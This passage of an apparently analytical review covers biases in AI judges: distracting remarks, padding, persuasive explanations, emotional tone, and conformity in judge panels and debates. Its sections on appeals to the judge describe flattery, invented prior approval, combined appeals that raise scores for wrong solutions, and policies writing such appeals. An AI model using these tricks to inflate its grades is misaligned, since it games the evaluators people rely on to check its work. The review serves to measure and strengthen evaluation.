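CALM's comparison with the plain prompt gives a clearer picture.

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
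| Claude 3.5 | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.037 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.119 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.729 | 0.856 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.925 | 0.135 |
| ChatGPT | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.193 |

Of the models tested, Claude 3.5 reacted most to claimed majorities but least to remarks about food. GPT-4-Turbo's excess is 13 points, although it identified such remarks every time Ye and colleagues asked it to check judging prompts for biases.

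On average, remarks about the better answer changed more verdicts than remarks about the worse one. Ye and colleagues suggest that irrelevant information disrupts the evaluation of strong answers more than that of weak ones. But the same pattern would appear if judges slightly penalized whichever assistant the remark described, because a penalty can change the verdict only when it falls on the answer that would otherwise win.

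### A control for adding any note

Any added sentence might change a few close verdicts, whatever its content. Lukassen and colleagues therefore included a neutral note saying that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. They compared it with notes giving the assistant one of six social identities, such as female or refugee. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for these notes and for the remark about food.

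| Judge | Food | Social identity | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

For these judges, the identity notes changed about as many verdicts as the neutral note, and the six identities had similar effects. In CALM, ChatGPT kept only 68% of its verdicts after an identity note was added. CALM has no neutral note, so some of the changes may have come from the presence of a note rather than the identity it mentioned. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that judges treat these groups fairly, since identity usually comes through in names, dialect or topic rather than an explicit label.

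The food remark also affected most of the judges about as much as the neutral note did. Gemini is the exception. It is the only one of the five 2026 language models that meets the researchers' criterion for distraction bias, and it does so narrowly, with an interval of 5 to 10. The food remark is longer than the neutral note and mentions macarons and matcha ice cream, so either its length or its content could explain the difference.

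None of the typed decision models has a distraction bias, and the odds of a changed verdict were almost the same for the food remark and the neutral note. The models also differed in which answer pairs the food remark affected, with an average correlation between two models of 0.11, compared with 0.57 for emotional tone. We would expect this if the remark mostly changes verdicts that were already close, and if which pairs are close varies from model to model.

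### Irrelevant and redundant material in the answer

Irrelevant material can appear in the answer as well as in the evaluator's prompt. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge that preferred an answer with broad coverage and generic advice to one that fitted the question better, even though some of the advice had nothing to do with the task.

The labels researchers use to check judges can have the same fault. In a case from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one answer gave a suitable title for an article, while the other buried a title among poems, unrelated instructions and another essay prompt. The reference label gave both answers 10 out of 10. A judge that correctly preferred the first answer would have lost marks for disagreeing with the label. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

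Lukassen and colleagues tested AI judges on answers padded with redundant sentences. When the worse answer was padded, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, while the 2026 models stayed at about 98%. Padding the better answer lowered the newer models' median accuracy from 97% to 85%, so they penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests padding and completeness separately. The researchers gave five judges answers expanded mostly with filler, and also complete answers alongside versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges could recognize the complete answers. Claude picked them in 96% of cases and slightly disfavored the padded answers. If a judge like Claude favors a long wrong answer, a simple preference for length is unlikely to be the reason.

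### Detailed errors against short correct answers

In *Style Over Substance*, an early test of rich but wrong answers, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and severity of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They then checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary. For a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep and a meditation teacher with an invented name, while the one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

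GPT-4 and Claude-1 each made 5,280 comparisons, judging the answers in both orders. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A lead of 110 points corresponds to an expected score of about 65%. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the answers on accuracy alone. The table gives the ratings for six of the 12 types.

| Answer | Words | GPT-4, overall | Claude-1, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only |
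|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1482 | 1320 | 1200 |
| One minor error | 100 | 1415 | 1265 | 1120 |
| Several minor errors | 100 | 1206 | 1182 | 993 |
| Correct, short | 50 | 1096 | 1052 | 1158 |
| Several major errors | 100 | 861 | 979 | 794 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 100 | 771 | 904 | 1018 |

Both judges rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Because the answers differed in length, this comparison can't show whether the extra detail or just the extra words raised the ratings. Among well-written answers of equal length, both judges ranked the correct ones first and those with major errors last. Bad grammar lowered ratings more than major errors did, since both judges rated answers with several major errors above equally long correct answers that had grammatical mistakes.

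When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with several minor errors, so it hadn't simply missed the errors. In some of its overall verdicts, it pointed out major errors and still preferred the longer answer. Its instructions were to consider both accuracy and level of detail, but they didn't specify how much each should count, so some of these verdicts reflect a questionable weighting rather than a failure to notice errors. Asking about accuracy separately helps with the weighting, but not with errors the judge doesn't notice.

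LLMBar, another early benchmark, tested whether judges resist superficially convincing answers. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) runs a similar test on research proposals. It changes how a proposal is presented while keeping the scientific idea the same, and finds that judges' assessments depend on the style.

### Nonsense with the right result

Of the tests in the suites, CALM's test with broken reasoning comes closest to using hidden errors, but its errors are obvious. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs a dollar less than a magazine. The answer with broken reasoning reaches the right price using "quantum shopping", unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The other answer is slangy, but its arithmetic is sound.

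Lukassen and colleagues counted how often judges stuck with the spoiled answer, beyond what chance would explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 35 of 100 cases and GPT-4o in 1. The 2026 language models ranged from 2 cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and of these only Gemini meets the criterion for a bias. CALM's own score for GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better, at 0.917 out of 1, and it is unclear why.

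These results are weak evidence that judges would catch subtler mistakes. The spoiled answers came from a prompt for reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible", whereas a realistic wrong answer might contain one faulty step among ten good ones. It is also odd that any 2026 model preferred the dragon's scale. Both answers in each pair reach the correct result, so a judge that mainly checks results would have to choose based on something else, such as style.

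### Detail and length in newer studies

More recent studies partly separate the effect of detail from that of length. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Li, Miao and colleagues in which the typed decision model Jev didn't prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the rejected answer was more elaborately written. Elaboration therefore seems to have an effect that length alone doesn't. In the bias search by Lai and colleagues, by contrast, removing the extra length eliminated most of the added errors, though it may also have removed some persuasive details.

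*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that concluded longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information. The information in a wrong answer may be false, and a judge that can't check it may still give credit for it.

A direct test would need correct and incorrect answers, each in a detailed and a plain version of the same length. Wu and Aji vary correctness and length, but they don't vary detail at a fixed length. The newer studies above don't vary both correctness and detail at a fixed length either.

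*Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests models on long legal research questions, and the models that wrote more also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This is probably because they were more capable, not because length itself helped. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with only about 990 words per answer, and the experts' reference answers averaged 536. By contrast, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites research in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones. Favoring detail could therefore make a judge more accurate when it compares strong and weak models, but less accurate when it compares several answers from the same model.

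### Explanations for wrong answers about images

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with it. They tested 14 multimodal judges, which can process images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. Of the answers, 96 are wrong and 84 are correct.

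GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the explanations. Some were ordinary justifications, some were the reasoning it produced along with the answer, and some were arguments using one of 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, or a dense presentation of information. The table shows how often judges rejected the answers on average.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
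| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Every kind of explanation made judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the additional correct acceptances nearly offset the additional wrong ones. The effect could still distort a benchmark. If two models were each right half the time and only one justified its answers, judges would accept about 79% of that model's answers and 67% of the other's at these average rates.

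Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its willingness to accept answers in general. If w is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and v the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(w) − z(v) and c = ½ · [z(w) + z(v)],

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a lower bar for acceptance. Gemma 3-12B, for example, rejected 46.9% of wrong answers and 28.6% of correct ones without explanations, which gives a d′ of 0.49 and a c of −0.32. With ordinary justifications, it rejected 21.9% and 10.7%. Its d′ barely changed, at 0.47, but its c fell to −1.01.

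The averages across judges show the same pattern. Judges accepted answers more readily with all three kinds of explanation, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change. On average, the explanations seem to have made the answers more convincing without making them easier to check.

When wrong answers came with explanations, the rate at which the eight open models rejected them fell by about 20 points, while the rate for four of the six proprietary models fell by 4 to 13. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

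Judges could be misled even on questions they could answer themselves. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, they gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

### Whether rhetoric does the work

Persuasive language does not appear to be what misled the judges. Persuasive arguments did no more damage than ordinary justifications, and the most rhetorical arguments did not do the most damage. Three language models rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how much persuasive rhetoric it contained. All 41 techniques scored higher than the ordinary justifications, but across techniques, the correlation between the rating and the drop in rejections of wrong answers was 0.00. Threats had the highest rating and the dense presentation of information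 the lowest, yet when the writer could see the image, they reduced rejections by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points.

Two controls suggest that reasons specific to the answer matter more than the mere presence of added text. Generic text that looked like an explanation but didn't discuss the question made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. The judges evidently considered whether an explanation supported the answer, even if they often failed to check it against the image.

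The study doesn't show that rhetoric is harmless on its own. The persuasive arguments were rewrites of plausible reasoning, so each could draw on specific reasons as well as rhetoric. The techniques' average ratings also covered only part of the scale, from about 1.8 to 3.0. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hwang, Lee and colleagues in which persuasive language raised scores for wrong solutions. We would need to compare that rise with the effect of adding plain reasons to tell whether rhetoric caused it.

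Even accurate details can make a wrong answer more convincing. In another test, which used questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with an ordinary justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the rate fell to 50%. The box correctly showed where the object was, but the object was still the wrong answer.

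A filter for manipulative language would miss both the red box and the ordinary justifications. Cai and colleagues had more success with instructions to the judge, which they tested by showing ten models persuasive explanations. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. But the results varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

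## Emotional tone, empathy and flattery

Even the most rhetorical arguments in the image tests gave reasons, but an answer can also appeal to emotion. In the decimal example, answer B might insist in an angry tone that 3.11 is larger, show empathy by comforting a user who is upset about failing a test, or flatter the judge by saying that someone with its expertise will surely agree. A policy can write all of these, since they are part of the answer.

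### CALM's tone test

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Verdicts often changed when the better answer was rewritten, but rarely when the worse one was. They concluded that judges tend to prefer answers without emotion.

ChatGPT was the least affected, with an excess of 19 changed verdicts per 100, compared with 29 to 34 for the other five judges. GPT-4-Turbo identified emotional wording in 96% of cases when asked, yet its excess was 34. Majorities and remarks about food also affected its verdicts even though it could recognize them.

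One case shows how a judge can justify such a change. The question was whether "laughter" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly said no, one formally and the other in slang. Claude 3.5 first chose the formal answer. When that answer was rewritten in an angry tone, ending with "Get it right!", the judge still called it "more direct and technically precise" but chose the slangy one because the confrontational tone might put users off. It called both answers accurate each time, although the formal one wrongly says that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet.

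### The effect in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM's emotional rewrites and got similar results for the two older judges. GPT-4o's excess was 30 in both studies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 19 in CALM and 17 in the rerun. The table shows the rerun's results for all seven language models.

| Judge | Excess per 100 verdicts | Accuracy, plain answers | Accuracy, worse answer emotional | Accuracy, better answer emotional |
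|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The 2026 judges still show the effect, with excesses of 29 to 38, so all of them react about as strongly as GPT-4o or more strongly. The excess averages over both placements, and emotion on the worse answer rarely changes a verdict, so it understates the effect when the better answer is emotional. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy falls by 76 points in that case, twice its excess.

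GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only judge in the table that becomes less accurate when the worse answer is emotional. It seems to favor some emotional rewrites, or at least to penalize them less than the other judges do.

All four tones count against an answer, cheerfulness the least. The next table gives the share of verdicts the median judge kept when the better answer had each tone. The CALM column is calculated from the published rates of its six judges.

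| Tone of the better answer | CALM's judges | Language models of 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 73% | 56% | 67% |
| Sad | 31% | 25% | 31% |
| Angry | 32% | 20% | 38% |
| Fearful | 27% | 24% | 27% |

Ye and colleagues describe fear as the most harmful tone, but sadness and anger are nearly as harmful. For the 2026 language models, anger is slightly more harmful than fear. Even a cheerful rewrite changes 44% of the median 2026 judge's verdicts.

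### Is it the tone or the clarity?

Both answers in each pair are supposed to reach the correct result, so GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy of 0.18 doesn't mean that it accepted wrong results. The test shows only that an emotional tone can outweigh an advantage in clarity. It can't show whether tone would also outweigh correctness, for instance whether a judge would prefer a polite but wrong answer of 3.11 to an angry but correct answer of 3.8.

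The rewrites may also have removed that advantage. GPT-4-Turbo had to keep each answer at its original length, so any words it added about feelings had to replace something else. Lukassen and colleagues say that only equally clear rewrites could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

Some rewrites seem to have stayed clear. In one example, the task is to find the total price of a blue car that costs $100 and a red car that is 40% cheaper. The angry answer includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still gives the discount, the price of the red car and the total of $160. A reader could follow it easily but might still prefer an answer that isn't insulting. The judge in the dictionary case gave this kind of reason. But rudeness is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because there is no obvious reason for cheerful or fearful answers to be insulting.

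For the 2026 judges, about 90% of the variation in changed verdicts depends on the prompt. This is weaker evidence for the clarity objection than it seems, because the calculation treats an emotional rewrite of the better answer and one of the worse answer as different prompts. Much of the 90% may therefore reflect which answer was emotional rather than whether the rewrite was clear.

The agreement between judges has the same problem. When an emotional rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's in 81% of cases. This figure overstates how much the judges agree about particular rewrites, because nearly all these changes occur when the better answer is emotional, and the average judge changes about 70% of its verdicts in that situation anyway.

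### Scores that hardly move

Xu and colleagues found almost no effect of tone when Llama-3.1-8B scored single answers from 1 to 10. Negative emotional wording lowered the average score by 0.07 points, from 5.84 to 5.77, and the drop ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the nine benchmarks. Their favorable version of the cue, which used neutral, scholarly terms instead of cheerful ones, raised the score by 0.17.

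Their example of the negative wording is an answer about a man lying on moss in a forest. The rewrite opens with "How could this be any clearer?", calls the moss wretched and the forest miserable, and otherwise keeps the original reasoning in the same order. CALM's rewrites often change more of the text, as in the car example, but have a similar sneering tone. That tone alone doesn't seem to be enough to make every judge reject an answer, since Llama's scores should then have fallen further.

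People rated 250 of these tone rewrites against the originals on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. The averages for accuracy, coherence, completeness and overall quality were between 2.97 and 3.02. Xu and colleagues don't say how many of the rated rewrites were emotional and how many scholarly, so opposite effects could partly cancel out in these averages. Those effects can't be large, though, because raters judged the rewrite worse overall in only 5.2% of ratings. If half of the rewrites were emotional and received all of the bad ratings, about 90% of their ratings would still have been equal or better.

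This makes the clarity objection more plausible for CALM, but the two studies differ in other ways too. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, older model, and it gave its scores without an explanation. The 2026 judges are mostly much stronger, and they wrote a comparison first, which may have drawn their attention to style. A comparison also puts a sneering answer beside a calm one. When both are correct, the judge has little except style to choose by, whereas a judge that scores one answer at a time can simply mark it correct.

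Llama's small shift suggests that scoring weakens the effect, or that the tone influences this judge little. An average drop of 0.07 could mean that 7 answers in 100 lost one point, which would change the outcome of few comparisons. Researchers could find out which difference matters by having the same judge both score and compare the answers, using rewrites from each study.

### Empathy towards the user

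None of these tone tests measures empathy. A cheerful solution to a problem about car prices doesn't respond to anyone's feelings, so we can infer little from the penalty for cheerfulness about how judges would treat a warm answer to someone who is frightened or grieving. These suites therefore provide too little evidence to conclude whether judges reward warmth at the expense of accuracy.

The dictionary case hints that judges could reward a kind tone. Claude 3.5 gave weight to how the user might feel about the answer, and the same reasoning would favor a kind answer over a cold one. But this is only one explanation from a 2024 judge, about a question where nobody was upset.

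Suppose a user has accidentally taken a double dose of a medicine and is afraid. One answer acknowledges the fear and tells the user to call a poison line. A second gives the same advice without the sympathy. A judge may be right to prefer the first, since a calmer user is more likely to act on the advice. A third answer is just as sympathetic as the first but says there is no need to call anyone. A judge that prefers the third answer to the second is putting warmth above safety.

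A useful test would need warm and plain versions of both correct and incorrect answers. It would also need to separate sympathy for a feeling from agreement with a claim. "It makes sense that you're worried" can be part of a good answer, but "you're right that it's harmless" is a medical claim that the judge should check. If the warm answers agreed with the user's claims more often, the judge might prefer them for that agreement rather than for their warmth.

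### Appeals to the judge

An appeal to the judge is harder to defend because it does nothing for the user. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such appeals raise scores for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, such as faulty arithmetic, faulty logic and misused symbols, and had people check the results. Fourteen AI judges then scored the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal.

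The researchers wrote five versions of each of seven appeals. The table describes the appeals and gives results for the four judges whose detailed scores appear in the main paper. Each appeal has 24 cases, one for each judge on each of six benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published changes.

| Appeal | What it tells the judge | Cases where the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
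|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | I made an effort, so please reflect it in the grade | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree with this | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has validated this | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Your expertise will let you see the reasoning | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
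| Majority | About 93% of people agree with this | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | This may be flawed, but I worked under hard conditions | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report the average rise only for cases in which the score rose, which makes every appeal look effective. Averaged over all cases, claimed majorities and pity lowered scores, and flattery hardly changed them. They also count any rise, however small, as a success, so an appeal with no effect would still succeed in about 12 of 24 cases by chance. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity succeeded in well over 12 cases, but claimed majorities succeeded in just under 12.

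An appeal to pity may fail because it admits that the solution has limitations. A judge could take this as a reason to look for errors, or just believe it. The consistency appeal works in the opposite direction by inventing an earlier approval, much like telling a judge that someone has already given the answer a high score.

### Differences between judges

The next table gives the average change over the six benchmarks for each judge, again calculated from the published figures.

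| Appeal | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +2.4% | +4.0% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | +2.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Identity | +1.5% | +1.1% | +4.6% | 0.0% |
| Authority | +1.4% | +0.9% | +4.6% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Majority | +1.4% | −0.4% | +0.6% | −4.5% |
| Pity | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

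GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher scores to solutions that claimed an expert's approval, while GPT-4o gave them slightly lower ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo also responded more favorably than GPT-4o to invented citations. On all six benchmarks, GPT-4o gave lower scores to solutions that claimed majority support, by about 0.14 points on average.

Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to these appeals. Among the 14 judges, they succeeded more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with Llama 3.1 8B, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. None of the judges is from 2026, so we don't know whether newer models penalize flattery the way they penalize emotional tone.

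The effects are small in absolute terms. The largest rise was 8%, from an average of 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5 Turbo read the consistency appeal in solutions to contest problems. A more typical rise of 3% adds about a tenth of a point to a score of 3.5. The judges were already generous without any appeal. GPT-4o gave the faulty solutions between 2.6 and 3.3 points out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo between 3.9 and 4.4. Some partial credit may be fair when most steps are right, but missing or forgiving errors is a bigger problem for these judges than susceptibility to flattery.

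The main test includes only wrong solutions, so we also can't tell whether appeals make judges worse at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones. Appeals might raise the scores of correct solutions just as much.

### Combining appeals and warning the judge

Two appeals together can raise scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, appeals to consistency and identity raised scores by 2.4% and 1.5% separately, but by about 7.8% together. Combining an expert's approval with a claimed majority raised them by about 6.4%, compared with 1.4% for either alone. Perhaps one appeal looks out of place while several begin to look like a real record of approval, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

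The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, each pair in both orders. Without appeals, solution A won 36% of comparisons, B won 41%, and the rest were ties. When the researchers added appeals to A, six of the seven raised its share of wins. The appeal to consistency raised it most, to 42%, but most of that gain came from ties, as B's share only fell to 40.5%. The appeal to pity left A at about 36% and raised B to 45%, with B's gain also coming from ties. With only 100 questions, differences of this size are uncertain.

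Hwang and colleagues then told the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. This instruction reduced the effects of consistency and pity but not those of identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to worsen the bias, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its justification.

They conclude that prompting can't effectively remove the effect, but this test is too limited to show that. It covers one judge and one benchmark, on which identity and reciprocity raised the average score only from 3.57 to 3.59 without the warning, so the warning had almost nothing to reduce. A better test would use the combined appeals, which raise this judge's scores several times as much, and would include correct solutions to check whether the warning lowers their scores too.

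## Conformity among judges that see each other's verdicts

Testers invented the majorities and expert opinions in the earlier experiments. Real ones arise when an evaluator uses several judges and shows each one the others' verdicts. A judge conforms if it then moves towards those verdicts because the other judges hold them.

### Asch's line experiments

In 1956, the psychologist Solomon Asch published the best-known experiments on human conformity. A male college student joined six to eight others for what looked like a test of eyesight. On each of 18 trials, everyone stated aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn.

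The 123 students in this position made errors on about 37% of those trials, while students who judged the lines without a group made errors less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never followed the majority. In a variation where the student wrote the answer down instead of announcing it, errors were much rarer.

Because people almost never misjudge such lines when alone, Asch could attribute nearly all the errors to the group. But language models often change their answers for no apparent reason, so testing them for conformity requires a more careful baseline.

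### Other reasons for agreement

Suppose three judges compare the answers to the decimal question. The first picks A, which correctly gives 3.8, and the other two pick B, which gives 3.11. After reading their verdicts, the first judge switches to B. It may have conformed, or another judge's bad argument that 11 is more than 8 may have persuaded it. It might also have switched if the evaluator had only asked it to look again.

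Judges can also agree without any contact. If all three learned the same mistake in training, they will all pick B from the start.

A tester can separate these explanations by varying what a judge sees before its second verdict. Asking again without new information shows how often the judge changes its verdict anyway. If it changes more often after seeing the other judges' verdicts, that suggests conformity, and if adding their reasons increases the rate further, that suggests persuasion.

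Conformity can be reasonable, since other judges' independent verdicts are evidence about which verdict is right. Psychologists call conformity informational when people follow others because the others may be right, and normative when people go along to fit in.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Evaluators combine judges in two main ways. In a panel, the judges vote separately and the majority decides. In a debate, they read each other's verdicts, usually with reasons, and then vote again. Members of a panel can't conform to each other, so their votes show how much judges agree independently.

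Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the judges classify text, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label is the one that most of 100 people chose. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges pick the better of two answers.

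Kohli measures the panel's information in effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula comes from survey sampling. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. With correlated votes, the variance is σ² · (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n, which is the same as for n_eff independent votes. For nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.4, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1. However many judges join the panel, the number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case.

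| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first set | 0.391 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second set | 0.354 | 2.3 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column doesn't show that panels are useless, because an evaluator can't identify the best judge without already knowing many correct verdicts. On the first task, the nine judges average 67.5% accuracy (calculated from their error rates), and the panel is 4.5 percentage points more accurate. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%.

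Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. On the first task, the judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some items are hard for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even if the judges had nothing else in common. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally often. The correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains only a little of the correlation. Items that are easy for people may still be hard for all current models, but that shared weakness would also make panels unreliable.

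Using judges from different developers hardly reduces the correlation between their errors, which is about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, is between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, found that judges that check facts often make the same errors. They changed a number or a name in true claims and asked three fairly small models whether each claim was true. All three accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was wrong, and 18 times as often when a name was wrong. An evaluator who checks a claim only when the judges disagree would miss all of these cases. When the same judges received a trusted reference, they never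 unanimously accepted a false claim. Giving judges better evidence may therefore help more than adding another judge that makes the same errors.

### Consistency in panels and debates

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests panels of judges and debates between judges, and concludes that panels usually help while debates often hurt. It measures how often a judge contradicts itself when two answers swap places. The pairs of answers are either easy, with answers from models of very different ability, or hard, with both answers from the same model. The table compares each panel with its best member, and each debate with a single judge that uses the same model.

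| Judges | Easy pairs, single judge | Easy pairs, group | Hard pairs, single judge | Hard pairs, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three stronger models | 7.2% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Panel of three weaker models | 13.3% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| Debate, Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Debate, Qwen3-30B | 18.0% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Debate improved the results only for Qwen3-30B on hard pairs, and even this gain is doubtful. The model contradicted itself on 52% of hard pairs with debate, but in the study's main test, which had no debate, it did so on only 41%.

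These results are compatible with Kohli's because panels can make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate. Voting averages out random errors but doesn't remove errors that the judges share.

Conformity may not have caused the poor results in debates. The debating judges were copies of one model playing roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist, and there was no control in which judges with the same roles voted separately. The roles may have made the judges less consistent even before they read each other's arguments.

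### How one round of debate removes disagreement

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) includes several of the missing controls. Seven judges from seven providers decided whether programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of debate. In each round, every judge read the other six judges' anonymous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. A full set of tests showed which programs were correct.

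On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate and to 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy barely changed, rising from 91.8% to 92.4% after three rounds. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them, so disagreement would not have alerted an evaluator to any of the errors.

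In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." This looks like conformity because the judge cited the majority rather than the code.

The controls show that most of the convergence can be explained without this. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in all conditions. The last two percentages are calculated from the published results.

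| What the judges saw before the second verdict | Unanimous decisions |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Judges just looking again produced 40 points of the total rise of about 51. Seeing the real verdicts added 6 points, and seeing the reasons added 4. Perhaps many dissenting judges had made a careless mistake that they corrected the second time. Conformity may still matter for the few programs that leave judges divided after a second look, because dissent is most useful there.

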